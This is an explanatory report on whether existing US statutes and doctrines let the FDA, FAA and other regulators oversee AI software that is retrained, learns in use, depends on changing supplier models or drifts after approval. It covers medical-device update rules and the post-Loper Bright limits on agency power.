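# Whether existing statutory authority can reach AI systems that change after approval

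## What happens to an approval when the approved software changes?

In United States law, a federal agency has only the powers that Congress has given it, which are called its statutory authority. An agency that acts outside that authority acts unlawfully, even if the action is useful.

Many of the statutes that empower safety regulators date from when products changed slowly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs before sale since 1938 and medical devices since 1976. The federal government has certified aircraft designs since the 1920s, a job that now belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In each case, a company submits a product, the agency examines it, and the permission applies to the product it examined.

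AI software often changes after regulators examine it. Developers retrain it, some systems adjust themselves using data they encounter in use, and many newer products run on a general-purpose model that a different company owns and revises. Whether older statutes give regulators enough power over such systems is a legal question, but part of the difficulty is engineering.

### Statute, regulation and guidance

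A statute is an act of Congress. It binds both companies and agencies, and only Congress can rewrite it. An agency writes a regulation, also called a "legislative rule," using power that a statute delegates to it. The regulation has the force of law, but only within the limits of that statute. The agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, and publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect, according to *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* lists action "in excess of its statutory authority" among the grounds on which a court may strike down a rule.

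Guidance is an agency's published view of how to comply, and it does not itself bind anyone. The FDA states in a standard notice on its guidance, quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens, that "guidance documents do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities." An agency can issue and withdraw guidance quickly because it can skip the notice-and-comment procedure.

Guidance labeled nonbinding can still constrain companies in practice. A federal appeals court once let companies challenge an Environmental Protection Agency guidance document on air monitoring, despite its usual nonbinding notice, because it required state authorities to act and so had legal consequences for the companies they licensed. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has told the FDA to ensure that its employees do not depart from guidance "without appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence".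 So a company that ignores FDA guidance breaks no law, but it can expect a more difficult review.

Updates to AI medical devices involve a statute, a regulation and agency guidance. In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA authorize certain device changes in advance. A regulation requires device makers to run a quality management system and keep records of how they design and check their products. In August 2025 the FDA issued guidance on what makers of AI software should include in a plan for future changes. The FDA could replace that guidance without asking Congress, but it could not use guidance or regulation to give itself the power that section 515C grants.

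### Permission before sale, and duties that never stop

Premarket review is a regulator's examination of a product before anyone may sell or use it. Laws of this type cover drugs, aircraft and medical devices, with lighter treatment for low-risk devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes device review as an evaluation at one point in time, with the expectation that the device will stay largely the same afterwards. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), a Bipartisan Policy Center brief, likewise traces how the FDA's frameworks developed around static devices.

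Most financial law instead imposes continuing duties, which apply to conduct or results whichever version of a system is running. A lender that uses an algorithm to decide on loans generally needs no federal approval for the algorithm. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids the lender to discriminate by race or sex, among other grounds, and entitles a rejected applicant to the reasons. These duties stay the same when the lender replaces its model. An investment adviser also owes duties to clients whether a person or a program picks the shares.

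The two approaches overlap somewhat. A bank needs a charter and a stock exchange must file rulebook changes with its regulator, though these permissions rarely apply to a model. Device makers also have continuing duties, such as reporting adverse events.

Still, change after approval strains premarket review much more. An approval rests on evidence about a particular version, and once the software changes, that evidence may no longer describe what patients or passengers are getting. The regulator can demand a fresh review for each change, which delays every update, including repairs. Or it can let the old approval cover the new version, in which case nobody has reviewed the product now in use. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, acknowledges that the first option limits how often a designer can update a system: the designer may retrain it on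 data from flights, but each new version needs its own safety assurance.

A continuing duty avoids this dilemma because no permission depends on a particular version of the software. But the regulator tends to intervene after harm has occurred, and must then work out which version caused it.

### Five kinds of change

Approved software can change in several quite different ways. A hypothetical example is a program that marks possible lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers, on CT scans. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. (The other main routes are De Novo, for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval, or PMA, for high-risk devices.) The program is typical of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices the FDA has authorized since 1995. The Congressional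 Research Service reports that most came through 510(k) and that radiology is among the leading fields. The program is initially locked, meaning that its behaviour is fixed until the maker releases a new version.

The maker knows that hospitals will buy new scanners, so it files a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its original submission. Under the plan, it will retrain the program once a year on images from new machines, test the result on a fixed set of scans labelled by radiologists, and release it only if it misses no more nodules than the previous version. This is a *planned update*, a change that the developer foresaw and described in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan include a description of the changes, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their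 impact. After the agency reviews the plan together with the device, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new submission for each.

Two years later the maker adds a feature that estimates how likely each nodule is to be cancerous. The plan doesn't cover this feature, so it is an *unplanned update*, and a new function this significant would require a new submission to the FDA. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the 2025 guidance also covers when a modification still requires a new submission. Of all the changes in this example, this one fits the old statute best, because the maker knows what it changed and when, and the agency has a new version to examine.

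If the program can adjust itself, it shifts its internal settings a little each time a radiologist deletes a false mark or adds a missing one. After some months, a veterans' clinic in Arizona and a university hospital in Ohio are running programs that behave differently, and the company released neither version. This is *learning in use*, in which a system changes itself based on data it receives after release. The FAA calls such a system "learning AI" and a locked one "learned AI". In its roadmap, the FAA states that no one can qualify each version, so any assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FDA has also been wary. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers, it wrote that it had yet to authorize any "unlocked" AI device, its term for one that keeps learning.

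A *supplier change* comes from outside the company. Suppose the maker uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which other firms build products, to turn the marks into a written report. If the model's owner replaces it, the report might describe the same six-millimetre spot in more reassuring words, even though the nodule-finding code hasn't changed. The maker may not know about the replacement, but it remains answerable for the device. The FDA compared the situation to ordinary bought-in software, where the manufacturer gives up control of the software's life cycle but "still bears the responsibility" for the device's continued safety. A maker could pay to keep using a fixed version of the supplier's model and choose when to switch, for as long as the supplier kept the old version running.

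According to the law firm McGuireWoods, a company called UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared a device of this general type, which UpDoc describes as the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. By August the FDA was asking the public how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' foundation models. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarizes the request.

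*Drift* is a fall in performance caused by changes in the conditions of use, not in the software. For example, a program that looks for cancer in scans may miss more cases after a hospital opens a screening programme and begins scanning healthier people with smaller nodules, or after it replaces its scanners and the images come out with a different texture.

Drift is hard to regulate because it involves no event that anyone would think to report. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a commentary by a specialist in device regulation, observes that the FDA's quality rules require fresh verification after release when a device's design changes, but the performance of generative AI may drift without any discrete modification. Detecting drift therefore requires someone to monitor the results. How to do this well is unsettled, so in September 2025 the FDA issued a call for evidence, *Measuring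 and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, which included questions on how patterns of clinical use affect a device's performance over time.

### What an agency may mean by "cannot"

An official who says an agency cannot regulate one of these changes may mean any of three things. Congress may never have given the agency the power, which is a gap in the statute that only Congress can close. The agency may have the power but not yet have written a rule that uses it, which is a gap in the rules that the agency can close alone, given time and staff. Or nobody may yet know how to show that the system is safe, which is a gap in method that requires research and that legislation cannot close.

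People often confuse limits in the statute, gaps in the rules and missing technical methods, and sometimes a single document contains all three. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA puts the societal effects of AI outside its authority, which marks a limit in the statute. It writes that learning systems "may necessitate new regulations", for instance on active monitoring or repeated certification, which points to a gap in the rules. It also states that the industry "lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI". The reason it gives is that conventional aviation assurance assumes a designer can explain every part of a design and trace each part back to a requirement, and no one can do that for the thousands of numerical weights in a neural network.

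For locked systems, though, the FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate. The main obstacle to certifying an aircraft with a locked neural network is therefore working out how to show that the network is safe. Later publications are consistent with this. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance, and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a federal research report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

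The FDA's position is less clear, partly because the agency has declined to state it. On the page introducing its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says it does not mean to address whether the paper's ideas fit its existing powers or would need new ones. Lenz thinks the proposals for review before sale fit existing processes, while those for monitoring afterwards may need new authority. The Congressional Research Service reports that some stakeholders want new powers for the agency and some consider the present ones sufficient. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA document the specific statutory changes it would need. Congress has since ordered the agency to assess its powers over AI devices already in use and to report any changes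 it needs.

Suppose the FDA wanted every maker of nodule-finding software to re-test its product each year to catch drift. The agency already has part of the power it would need, since it told its advisers in 2024 that it can require monitoring as a condition of sale for some moderate-risk devices. For those devices, it may need only a new rule. But hospitals often do not learn for years which unmarked scans showed a cancer, so even a maker that checks for drift would struggle to detect a fall in accuracy. Broader monitoring power from Congress would not remove the need for a useful test.

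The statutory question is harder when a supplier makes the change. The FDA's device powers depend on a product being intended for use as a medical device, and the agency acknowledges that foundation models generally are not. The FDA can hold the maker of the nodule program responsible, but it is much less clear whether the agency can require anything of the supplier that replaced the program's model.

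### The four sectors

A drug does not learn, so AI usually enters drug law indirectly, when a company uses it to produce evidence for an application. The FDA has issued draft guidance on that use, which Hogan Lovells' *FDA's evolving regulatory framework for AI use* describes. The four sectors compare as follows, in simplified form.

| Sector | What the regulator approves | Regulator | What brings the regulator back |
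|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | A device for a stated use, before sale (most low-risk devices are exempt) | FDA | A significant change outside an authorized plan; reports of injury or malfunction |
| Drugs | A drug, with its labelling and manufacturing process | FDA | A major change to the drug, its labelling or its manufacture; new safety information |
| Finance | Mostly firms, through registration or a charter; rarely a model | Securities, derivatives and banking regulators | A routine examination, a complaint or a suspected breach, whichever version is running |
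| Aviation | The design of an aircraft, engine or propeller, through a type certificate | FAA | A change to the certified design; a safety problem in service |

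## How do courts decide that an agency has exceeded its statute?

A court decides whether an agency has exceeded its statute only when somebody sues. A company that objects to a rule can ask a federal court to set it aside under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how agencies make rules and how judges review them. The court will do so if it concludes that Congress never gave the agency the power it used. On this ground, a federal appeals court struck down the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules for private fund advisers in 2024, and a federal district court in Texas struck down an FDA rule on laboratory tests in 2025.

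Since 1984, the Supreme Court has changed how much weight courts should give an agency's own interpretation of its statute.

### Chevron and its end

*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) concerned the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had let states treat all the polluting equipment in one industrial grouping as a single source. The Supreme Court upheld this and gave judges a two-step method, known as *Chevron* deference. Judges first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question, and if it had, they followed Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even one they would not have chosen themselves. This helped regulators of new technology, because a device law written in 1976 would not address retraining a neural network.

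The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether fishing companies had to pay for the federal monitors aboard their boats. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which the reviewing court must "decide all relevant questions of law". A statute has a best reading, he reasoned, and judges must find it. Ambiguity alone doesn't let the agency choose the statute's meaning, least of all when the ambiguity concerns the extent of the agency's power.

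Roberts left in place both the earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron and judges' duty to defer to agencies on facts and policy. Under the APA, courts can overturn an agency on those questions only if it acted arbitrarily or, in formal proceedings, without substantial evidence.

The FDA may have lost less than it seems from the end of Chevron deference. *How Courts Reviewed FDA Action Before Chevron and May Again After* (Orr, Trinh and Yin, 2026) found that the agency's win rate in court was the same before and after 1984, although judges came to rely heavily on Chevron to explain their decisions. Win rates are weak evidence here, though, because an agency that expects deference may take bolder positions, and a steady rate could hide that.

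### When the statute leaves the choice to the agency

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency discretion. Roberts described several ways Congress does this. It can tell an agency to define a term. For example, one nuclear safety law requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that phrase by regulation. Congress can also let an agency fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides the limits of the discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them, without asking whether it made the best choice.

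Safety statutes use many flexible terms, so an agency's authority depends heavily on how readily judges read those terms as grants of discretion. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, observe that *Loper Bright*'s discussion of such grants arguably echoes *Chevron*, the doctrine it replaced. *Chevron's Legacy* (2025), an essay in the Harvard Law Review Forum, says a statute may delegate interpretive power without doing so explicitly. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be "Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright"?* summarizes a proposal by a law professor named Stephenson that would go further. He would revive a method from the 1940s, under which an imprecise term can be an implied grant of discretion unless the dispute is a pure question of law. But Chief Justice Roberts described that method as narrow and noted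 that the Court had applied it inconsistently even at the time.

The Regulatory Review's *Judicial Deference and FDA* (2026) describes an argument by Erika Lietzan, a law professor at the University of Missouri. She argues that judges will decide for themselves what "safe and effective" means in the drug statute, but should defer to the FDA on whether a given drug meets that standard, because Congress gave that decision to the agency. On this view, much of what the FDA used to defend as interpretation was policymaking.

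The line between legal and scientific questions can be hard to draw. Justice Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* gives the example of the FDA's definition of a "protein", and it isn't obvious whether that is a question of law or of biochemistry. Mondaq's *Loper Bright's Implications for the Food and Drug Administration and Regulated Industry* notes that the agency's scientific and legal readings may be impossible to separate. The agency also has a strong incentive to base its decisions on findings of fact, which receive more deference, and Morgan Lewis' *Life Sciences Post-Chevron* (2024) predicts that it will favour them over readings of law.

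Where Congress has granted an agency no discretion, the agency's reading of the statute can still persuade a court. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the reading's weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is, and how consistent it has been. Roberts added that a reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. New readings about AI are weak on that last point, because the FDA had no settled view of machine learning in 1976. The agency's expertise could help more. If it explained, with data, how retraining changes the errors a diagnostic program makes, a judge might find that informative but would be free to disagree about the law.

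### The major questions doctrine

Courts apply a stricter test to some claims of agency power. In 1996 the FDA classed nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it, and restricted sales to minors. The statute's wording could support this, since nicotine plainly affects the functioning of the body. But in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), an early version of the stricter test, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim. Justice O'Connor's majority opinion reasoned that the statute requires products to be safe, and the FDA had itself found tobacco deadly, so the agency's logic would have obliged it to ban cigarettes. Yet Congress had passed several tobacco laws of its own, while FDA officials repeatedly told it that they had no jurisdiction. O'Connor wrote that in "extraordinary cases" judges should hesitate before concluding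 that Congress had implicitly delegated so large a decision.

The Court gave the doctrine its name and its present force in the U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the EPA to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency read this as allowing it to move the country's electricity from 38% coal to 27% by 2030. Roberts replied that in such a case a plausible reading is not enough, and that the agency needs "clear congressional authorization". Several features made this an extraordinary case:

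- the agency had found a sweeping new power in an old statute;
- the provision was a minor one that it had rarely used;
- the economic stakes were very large;
- Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme.

This history makes it risky for an agency to discuss the limits of its powers. If the FDA tells Congress that it needs new authority over AI devices, a later challenger can quote the statement. Failed bills might also hurt the FDA. O'Connor said her decision did not rest on bills Congress had rejected, but Roberts counted Congress's refusals against the EPA.

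The U.S. Supreme Court most recently considered the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on February 20. The Court held 6–3 that a 1977 emergency law letting the President "regulate" importation does not let him impose tariffs. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation and saw no need for it. The dissenters, led by Justice Kavanaugh, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the majority as sharply fractured over the doctrine, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) says the doctrine now looks "more tenuous".

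Even if that is so, regulators have little reason for comfort. The tariff ruling did not overturn *West Virginia*, and an exception for foreign affairs would not help the FDA or the FAA. All six Justices in the majority also joined the part of the opinion that cites, as strong evidence that the law contains no tariff power, the fact that no earlier President had found one there. So an agency that claims a new power under an old statute has a problem even with judges who dislike the major questions doctrine.

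### Two invented claims

If the FDA announced that a retrained model is a new product, the maker of the lung-nodule program from the earlier example would need a new review after every retraining. Courts would not defer to the agency on what counts as a device. The statutory definition covers an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance" or similar article, but it doesn't help determine when a changed article has become a new one.

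The statute's wording on new and changed devices matters more. For devices on the 510(k) route, the statute requires notice from a company that proposes to "begin" introducing a device into commerce. For high-risk devices with full approval, it requires a supplementary application for a change that "affects safety or effectiveness". That wording weakens the FDA's hypothetical claim because it implies that a device can change and still be the same device. Section 515C, the 2022 provision on change control plans, weakens it further by letting makers carry out authorized changes without a new submission. O'Connor read the older device provisions in the light of later and more specific laws, and a judge would probably do the same here and reject the blanket claim.

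A narrower claim would be much more likely to hold up in court. If the FDA found that one retraining had affected the program's safety, it would be applying a statutory test to facts, and a judge would mostly ask whether the agency had reasoned properly.

Suppose the FDA told manufacturers that it may demand continuous performance data, and required monthly accuracy figures for as long as a device stayed in use. The device statute obliges manufacturers to make any reports the agency may "by regulation reasonably require" to assure safety and effectiveness. "Reasonably" is close to one of Roberts's examples of a word that gives an agency flexibility. Another provision, which the FDA used for tobacco, allows it to restrict a device's sale, distribution or use on "such other conditions" as it prescribes, if nothing less would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A challenger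 would reply that a duty to send in data for years is not a condition on sale or use, so the reporting provision looks like the safer legal basis.

This second claim would have a good chance of succeeding, within limits. Both provisions require a regulation, so the FDA could not impose the duty through guidance. The reporting provision also forbids unduly burdensome requirements, and the agency would have to explain what the monthly figures were for. That could be difficult in the nodule case, because missed cancers come to light slowly.

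Neither claim looks like a major question as long as it concerns medical devices, which the FDA has regulated for decades. It would be different if the agency demanded data from every company that owns a foundation model on which a device runs, because it would then be using an old statute to supervise a large industry that Congress never mentioned, which is close to what it tried with tobacco.

### Who can sue

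To bring a case in federal court, a party must have standing, which means an injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could remedy. Companies burdened by a rule meet this test easily. In *West Virginia*, the Court saw "little question" that the rule injured the states, because they were the object of its requirements. McConnell (2025) reports on the Drug and Device Law blog that the judge in the laboratory tests case easily found that the plaintiffs had standing.

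A lenient reading of the statute is harder to challenge in court. If the FDA decided that annual retraining never needed review, the makers of those devices would have no reason to sue. A patient whose tumour the retrained program missed might sue, but would have to show that a review would have caught the fault. People who merely fear that the agency has become too lax generally lack standing to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who neither prescribed nor used the abortion drug mifepristone lacked standing to challenge the FDA's decision to relax its conditions on the drug. A rival firm that had paid for a full review would have a better case. If the FDA simply chose not to enforce a requirement, judges would presume under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), another FDA case, that they can't review that choice.

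Courts review statutory readings that expand an agency's power far more often than readings that are lenient toward those it regulates. The lack of any ruling against a lenient policy on software updates is therefore weak evidence that the statute permits the policy.

Companies burdened by a rule don't always sue either. Lietzan (2026), in *FDA After Loper Bright*, suggests that regulated firms may prefer not to "upset the apple cart", and most will need the agency's goodwill for their next product. But she also points out that specialists have absorbed some FDA readings of the statute that are half a century old, and that a judge new to them may disagree. As *Temporal patterns in biosecurity-related regulation before and after Loper Bright* explains, the Supreme Court held in 2024 that the six-year limit for challenging a rule runs from the plaintiff's injury, not from the date of the rule.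 An AI company founded last year could therefore challenge a device regulation from the 1970s.

### Guidance as a rule in disguise

Judges can normally review only final agency action with legal consequences, so they usually cannot review non-binding guidance. *The future of AI regulation in drug development* notes that the FDA's heavy reliance on informal guidance lets it stay flexible and avoid legal challenges, though critics think it makes the agency less accountable.

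A challenger can argue that an agency's guidance is really a legislative rule, which the agency should have put through notice and comment. The usual disclaimer that a document is only guidance doesn't decide the matter, as the case over the EPA's air-monitoring guidance shows. Judges look at whether the text uses mandatory language, whether agency staff treat it as settled, and whether a company that departs from it faces legal consequences.

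The FDA's 2025 guidance on change control plans consists mostly of recommendations. If reviewers began to refuse every plan that lacked some item found only in the guidance, a company could have grounds for a procedural challenge. Winning that challenge would not settle whether Congress gave the FDA the power to impose the requirement, and the agency could issue it again as a regulation. A challenger who wants a lasting result also has to argue that the requirement contradicts the statute. *Loper Bright* made little difference to challenges of this kind, since courts did not ordinarily give guidance *Chevron* deference even before that decision.

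### What scholars expect for AI

Of the recent writers, Lietzan is the most confident that a broad safety statute still gives its agency enough room to act. Her argument isn't specifically about AI, but it applies well to decisions about individual AI devices, which closely resemble the product decisions that Congress assigned to the FDA. *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* is more guarded. It describes existing laws as a reasonable basis for overseeing AI, citing the FDA's work on medical devices and the FAA's on drones, but predicts that such results will be harder to achieve now that judges have the final say on what statutes mean.

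Barbara Evans, Azra Bihorac and Eric Rosenthal argue that agencies have already exceeded their authority. In an abstract in the Food and Drug Law Institute's *2024 FDLJ Symposium Abstracts*, they blame "AI exceptionalism", the belief that AI poses unique risks that call for urgent action. They think this belief leads regulators to force old rules into uses for which the rules are poorly suited, and to go beyond what the law allows.

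Writers on the most capable general-purpose models mostly conclude that agencies need new legislation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that no agency can now require licences for AI models and that, under the major questions doctrine and *Loper Bright*, Congress must grant that power. This is compatible with Lietzan's view, because licensing models as such would be a new kind of regulation, while the FDA already decides whether scan-reading programs are safe.

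Even a new statute could run into the same doctrines as the technology changes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists the end of Chevron deference and the major questions doctrine among the obstacles to updating regulatory definitions quickly. Congress could partly remove these obstacles by telling the agency to define the term by regulation, as the nuclear safety law does. The agency could then revise its definition without having to persuade a judge that the statute's original wording already covered the new systems.

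## When does changed medical software need a new FDA review?

The medical device law Congress passed in 1976 sorts devices into three classes by risk. Under the "general controls" that apply to every class, makers must register with the FDA, list their devices, report certain injuries and malfunctions, and run a quality system. Class I holds the simplest products, such as tongue depressors, most of which go on sale without FDA review. Class II devices carry moderate risk and usually need a 510(k) clearance. Class III devices, such as implanted pacemakers, need premarket approval (PMA), which normally requires clinical evidence.

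In a 510(k) review, the maker compares its device's intended use, technology and test performance with those of a device already on sale, and does not have to run prospective tests on patients. A device with nothing comparable on the market falls into Class III by default, even if it is fairly harmless. Through the De Novo route, the FDA can instead place the new type of device in Class I or II, and makers of later products can then use it as their point of comparison.

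Most AI devices are Class II, so the rule on changes to cleared devices is the most important one for their makers. It also covers Class II devices authorized through the De Novo pathway.

### The test for cleared devices

The regulation 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires the maker of a cleared device to file a new 510(k) before making a major change in intended use or a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The maker may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

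The word "could" makes this a broad test. If the maker's risk assessment shows that a significant effect is possible, the maker has to file even if its own tests then go well. Beneficial effects count too, so a retraining that greatly improved the lung-nodule program's detection rate would need review.

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns the regulation into a sequence of questions. A maker that intends a significant effect on safety or effectiveness, for example to reduce a known risk, will probably need a new 510(k) and can stop there. Otherwise it asks:

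1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the maker records the change and files nothing.
2. Does the change only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? Again, a record is usually enough.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version doesn't already control, or call for a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).
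4. Could the change significantly affect clinical function, or performance specifications tied directly to the intended use? If so, it probably needs one too.

If a change passes all four tests, the maker usually records it in its own files instead of seeking a new FDA review. There are exceptions. For example, a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need review even if the maker claims the same performance as before.

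In one example from the guidance, a laboratory analyser becomes 5% faster because it moves samples more quickly, and the maker doesn't need to file a new 510(k). In another, an analyser becomes 20% faster because the maker has shortened the chemical reaction. This could affect the results, so the maker does need to file. In the example closest to machine learning, a maker improves an algorithm that detects life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care. The change alters how many true and false alarms the device produces, and the maker has to file a new 510(k).

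Retraining a diagnostic model usually resembles the heart-rhythm case, because retraining is meant to change the model's output. Software faults are systematic, so ordinary statistics can't give the probability of a failure. The FDA advises makers that can't estimate the overall probability of harm to judge the risk by severity alone. The possible harm from a program that looks for cancer is severe, which also favors a new review.

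The manufacturer first decides whether a change needs a new 510(k). If it decides that none is needed, it keeps a record of its reasons, which the FDA may not see unless an inspector asks. The manufacturer must compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, not with its own previous release, so a long series of small changes can eventually trigger a review. This process depends heavily on the manufacturer's competence and good faith. The FDA concedes that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently.

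### The test for approved devices

High-risk devices are subject to a stricter rule, 21 CFR 814.39, which covers any change "affecting the safety or effectiveness" of the device, without the qualifier "significantly." The holder of a premarket approval (PMA) must submit a supplement and wait for approval before making such a change.

The amount of review varies with the change. According to the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*, a new medical use usually requires substantial clinical data and perhaps an outside advisory panel. A significant software change goes through a 180-day supplement, often supported only by new laboratory testing. The agency and the company can settle a minor change together in a meeting. Changes with no effect on safety or effectiveness are recorded in an annual report or the company's files.

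Some changes that make a device safer can take effect before the FDA approves them, but only if they involve labelling, quality controls or manufacturing. Retraining an algorithm to miss fewer tumours would not ordinarily qualify.

### Why makers locked their software

The 510(k) regulation applies to a device that is "about to be significantly changed". This assumes that somebody decides on the change and can delay it until the FDA has cleared it. A nodule program that adjusts itself after each radiologist's correction changes without that decision or delay. Its maker could file repeatedly, or risk assuming that the adjustments would never be significant, individually or together. The simplest option was to turn off the learning before sale.

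Hogan Lovells (2019) reported that the FDA had until then authorized only locked algorithms, and that developers verified and validated them at each update.

The FDA set out what it thought was wrong with this in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. It wrote that the traditional approach to devices "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies". Software that could learn from real patients was being sold in a form that could not, and even locked products faced a new review for many retrainings. The agency sorted the changes it expected into three groups:

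- changes in performance, such as retraining a program to find more suspicious breast lesions;
- changes in inputs, such as accepting scans from another manufacturer's machine;
- changes in intended use, such as extending a product from adults to children.

The paper mainly criticises the rules for holding back improvement. It bases this criticism on the nature of the technology and does not count updates that makers had delayed or abandoned. It proposes that the FDA review a plan for future changes together with the device, drawing on a pilot programme for assessing developers as well as products. In return, makers would monitor performance in use and report periodically to the FDA.

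It was unclear even then whether the approach would need a new law. Scott Gottlieb, the FDA's commissioner, said the agency aimed to apply its current authorities in new ways. The paper said the approach "may require additional statutory authority to implement fully", and a footnote said the same about new reporting mechanisms.

The FDA wrote the rule that determines when a changed device needs a new 510(k), and it could arguably have loosened that rule through notice and comment. But the duty to file PMA supplements is in the statute, so no regulation could remove it. The obstacle to planned updates therefore seems to have been in the regulations for most AI devices and in the statute for high-risk ones. Congress addressed both in 2022 by authorizing change control plans.

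### Powers after sale

The FDA has several powers over devices already in use. Its quality rules require makers of finished devices to review, approve and document design changes, including those that need no new 510(k), and to show inspectors the records. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too.

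Companies start most recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death. Section 522 of the statute also lets it order a surveillance study of a Class II or III device whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. These studies generally run for up to three years. For high-risk devices, the federal regulation on *Postapproval Requirements* lets the agency attach continuing conditions to the approval.

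In principle, these powers cover learning in use fairly well. The quality rules make the maker responsible for design changes, so it can't lawfully release a program that rewrites itself and then disclaim responsibility for the results. If one hospital's copy goes wrong, the maker can restore the last cleared version, probably without a new 510(k), because the guidance's second question covers that case. Finding the faulty copy is harder, because the FDA can learn little from an injury report in Ohio about a version that exists only in Arizona.

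The 2017 guidance gives an example of a *supplier change* that doesn't transfer well to AI. A patient monitor contains another company's blood-oxygen sensor. The supplier revises the sensor, which now reports a new version number, and the monitor's maker updates its software to recognize it. No 510(k) is needed because the sensor's specifications for collecting and processing data stay the same. But the maker in this example knows that the sensor has changed and what it still does. The FDA expects makers to know which versions of third-party software their devices contain, but the maker of a device that calls a foundation model on another company's servers may not know which version it is using. A recall might also do little to help if the supplier has already retired the version that worked.

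*Drift*, which involves no change to the software, largely escapes both review and incident reporting. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that tells a patient there is an 80% chance of disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can call that a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the program gives a hundred patients an 80% chance and only thirty are ill, its estimates are clearly wrong. But the reporting system collects individual cases, none of which would show the error.

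Someone who has the data can detect drift. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a tool that the Veterans Health Administration uses to identify high-risk patients. Using nearly 28 million observations of 7.2 million veterans, they found that the tool's positive predictive value had fallen, meaning that a smaller share of the patients it flagged went on to have the predicted outcome. The study doesn't present the tool as an FDA-authorized device, but it shows how many records one health system could use to check for drift. Few device makers could match that number.

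The FDA could use a section 522 order to require a maker to collect this kind of population data. But it would have to issue such orders device by device, and only for devices that meet the statutory criteria.

### What the reports and recalls show

Babic and colleagues linked 823 cleared AI devices to the FDA's database of adverse events and found 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. (The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, which is hard to square with its own breakdown, where the top four product types make up about 82%.)

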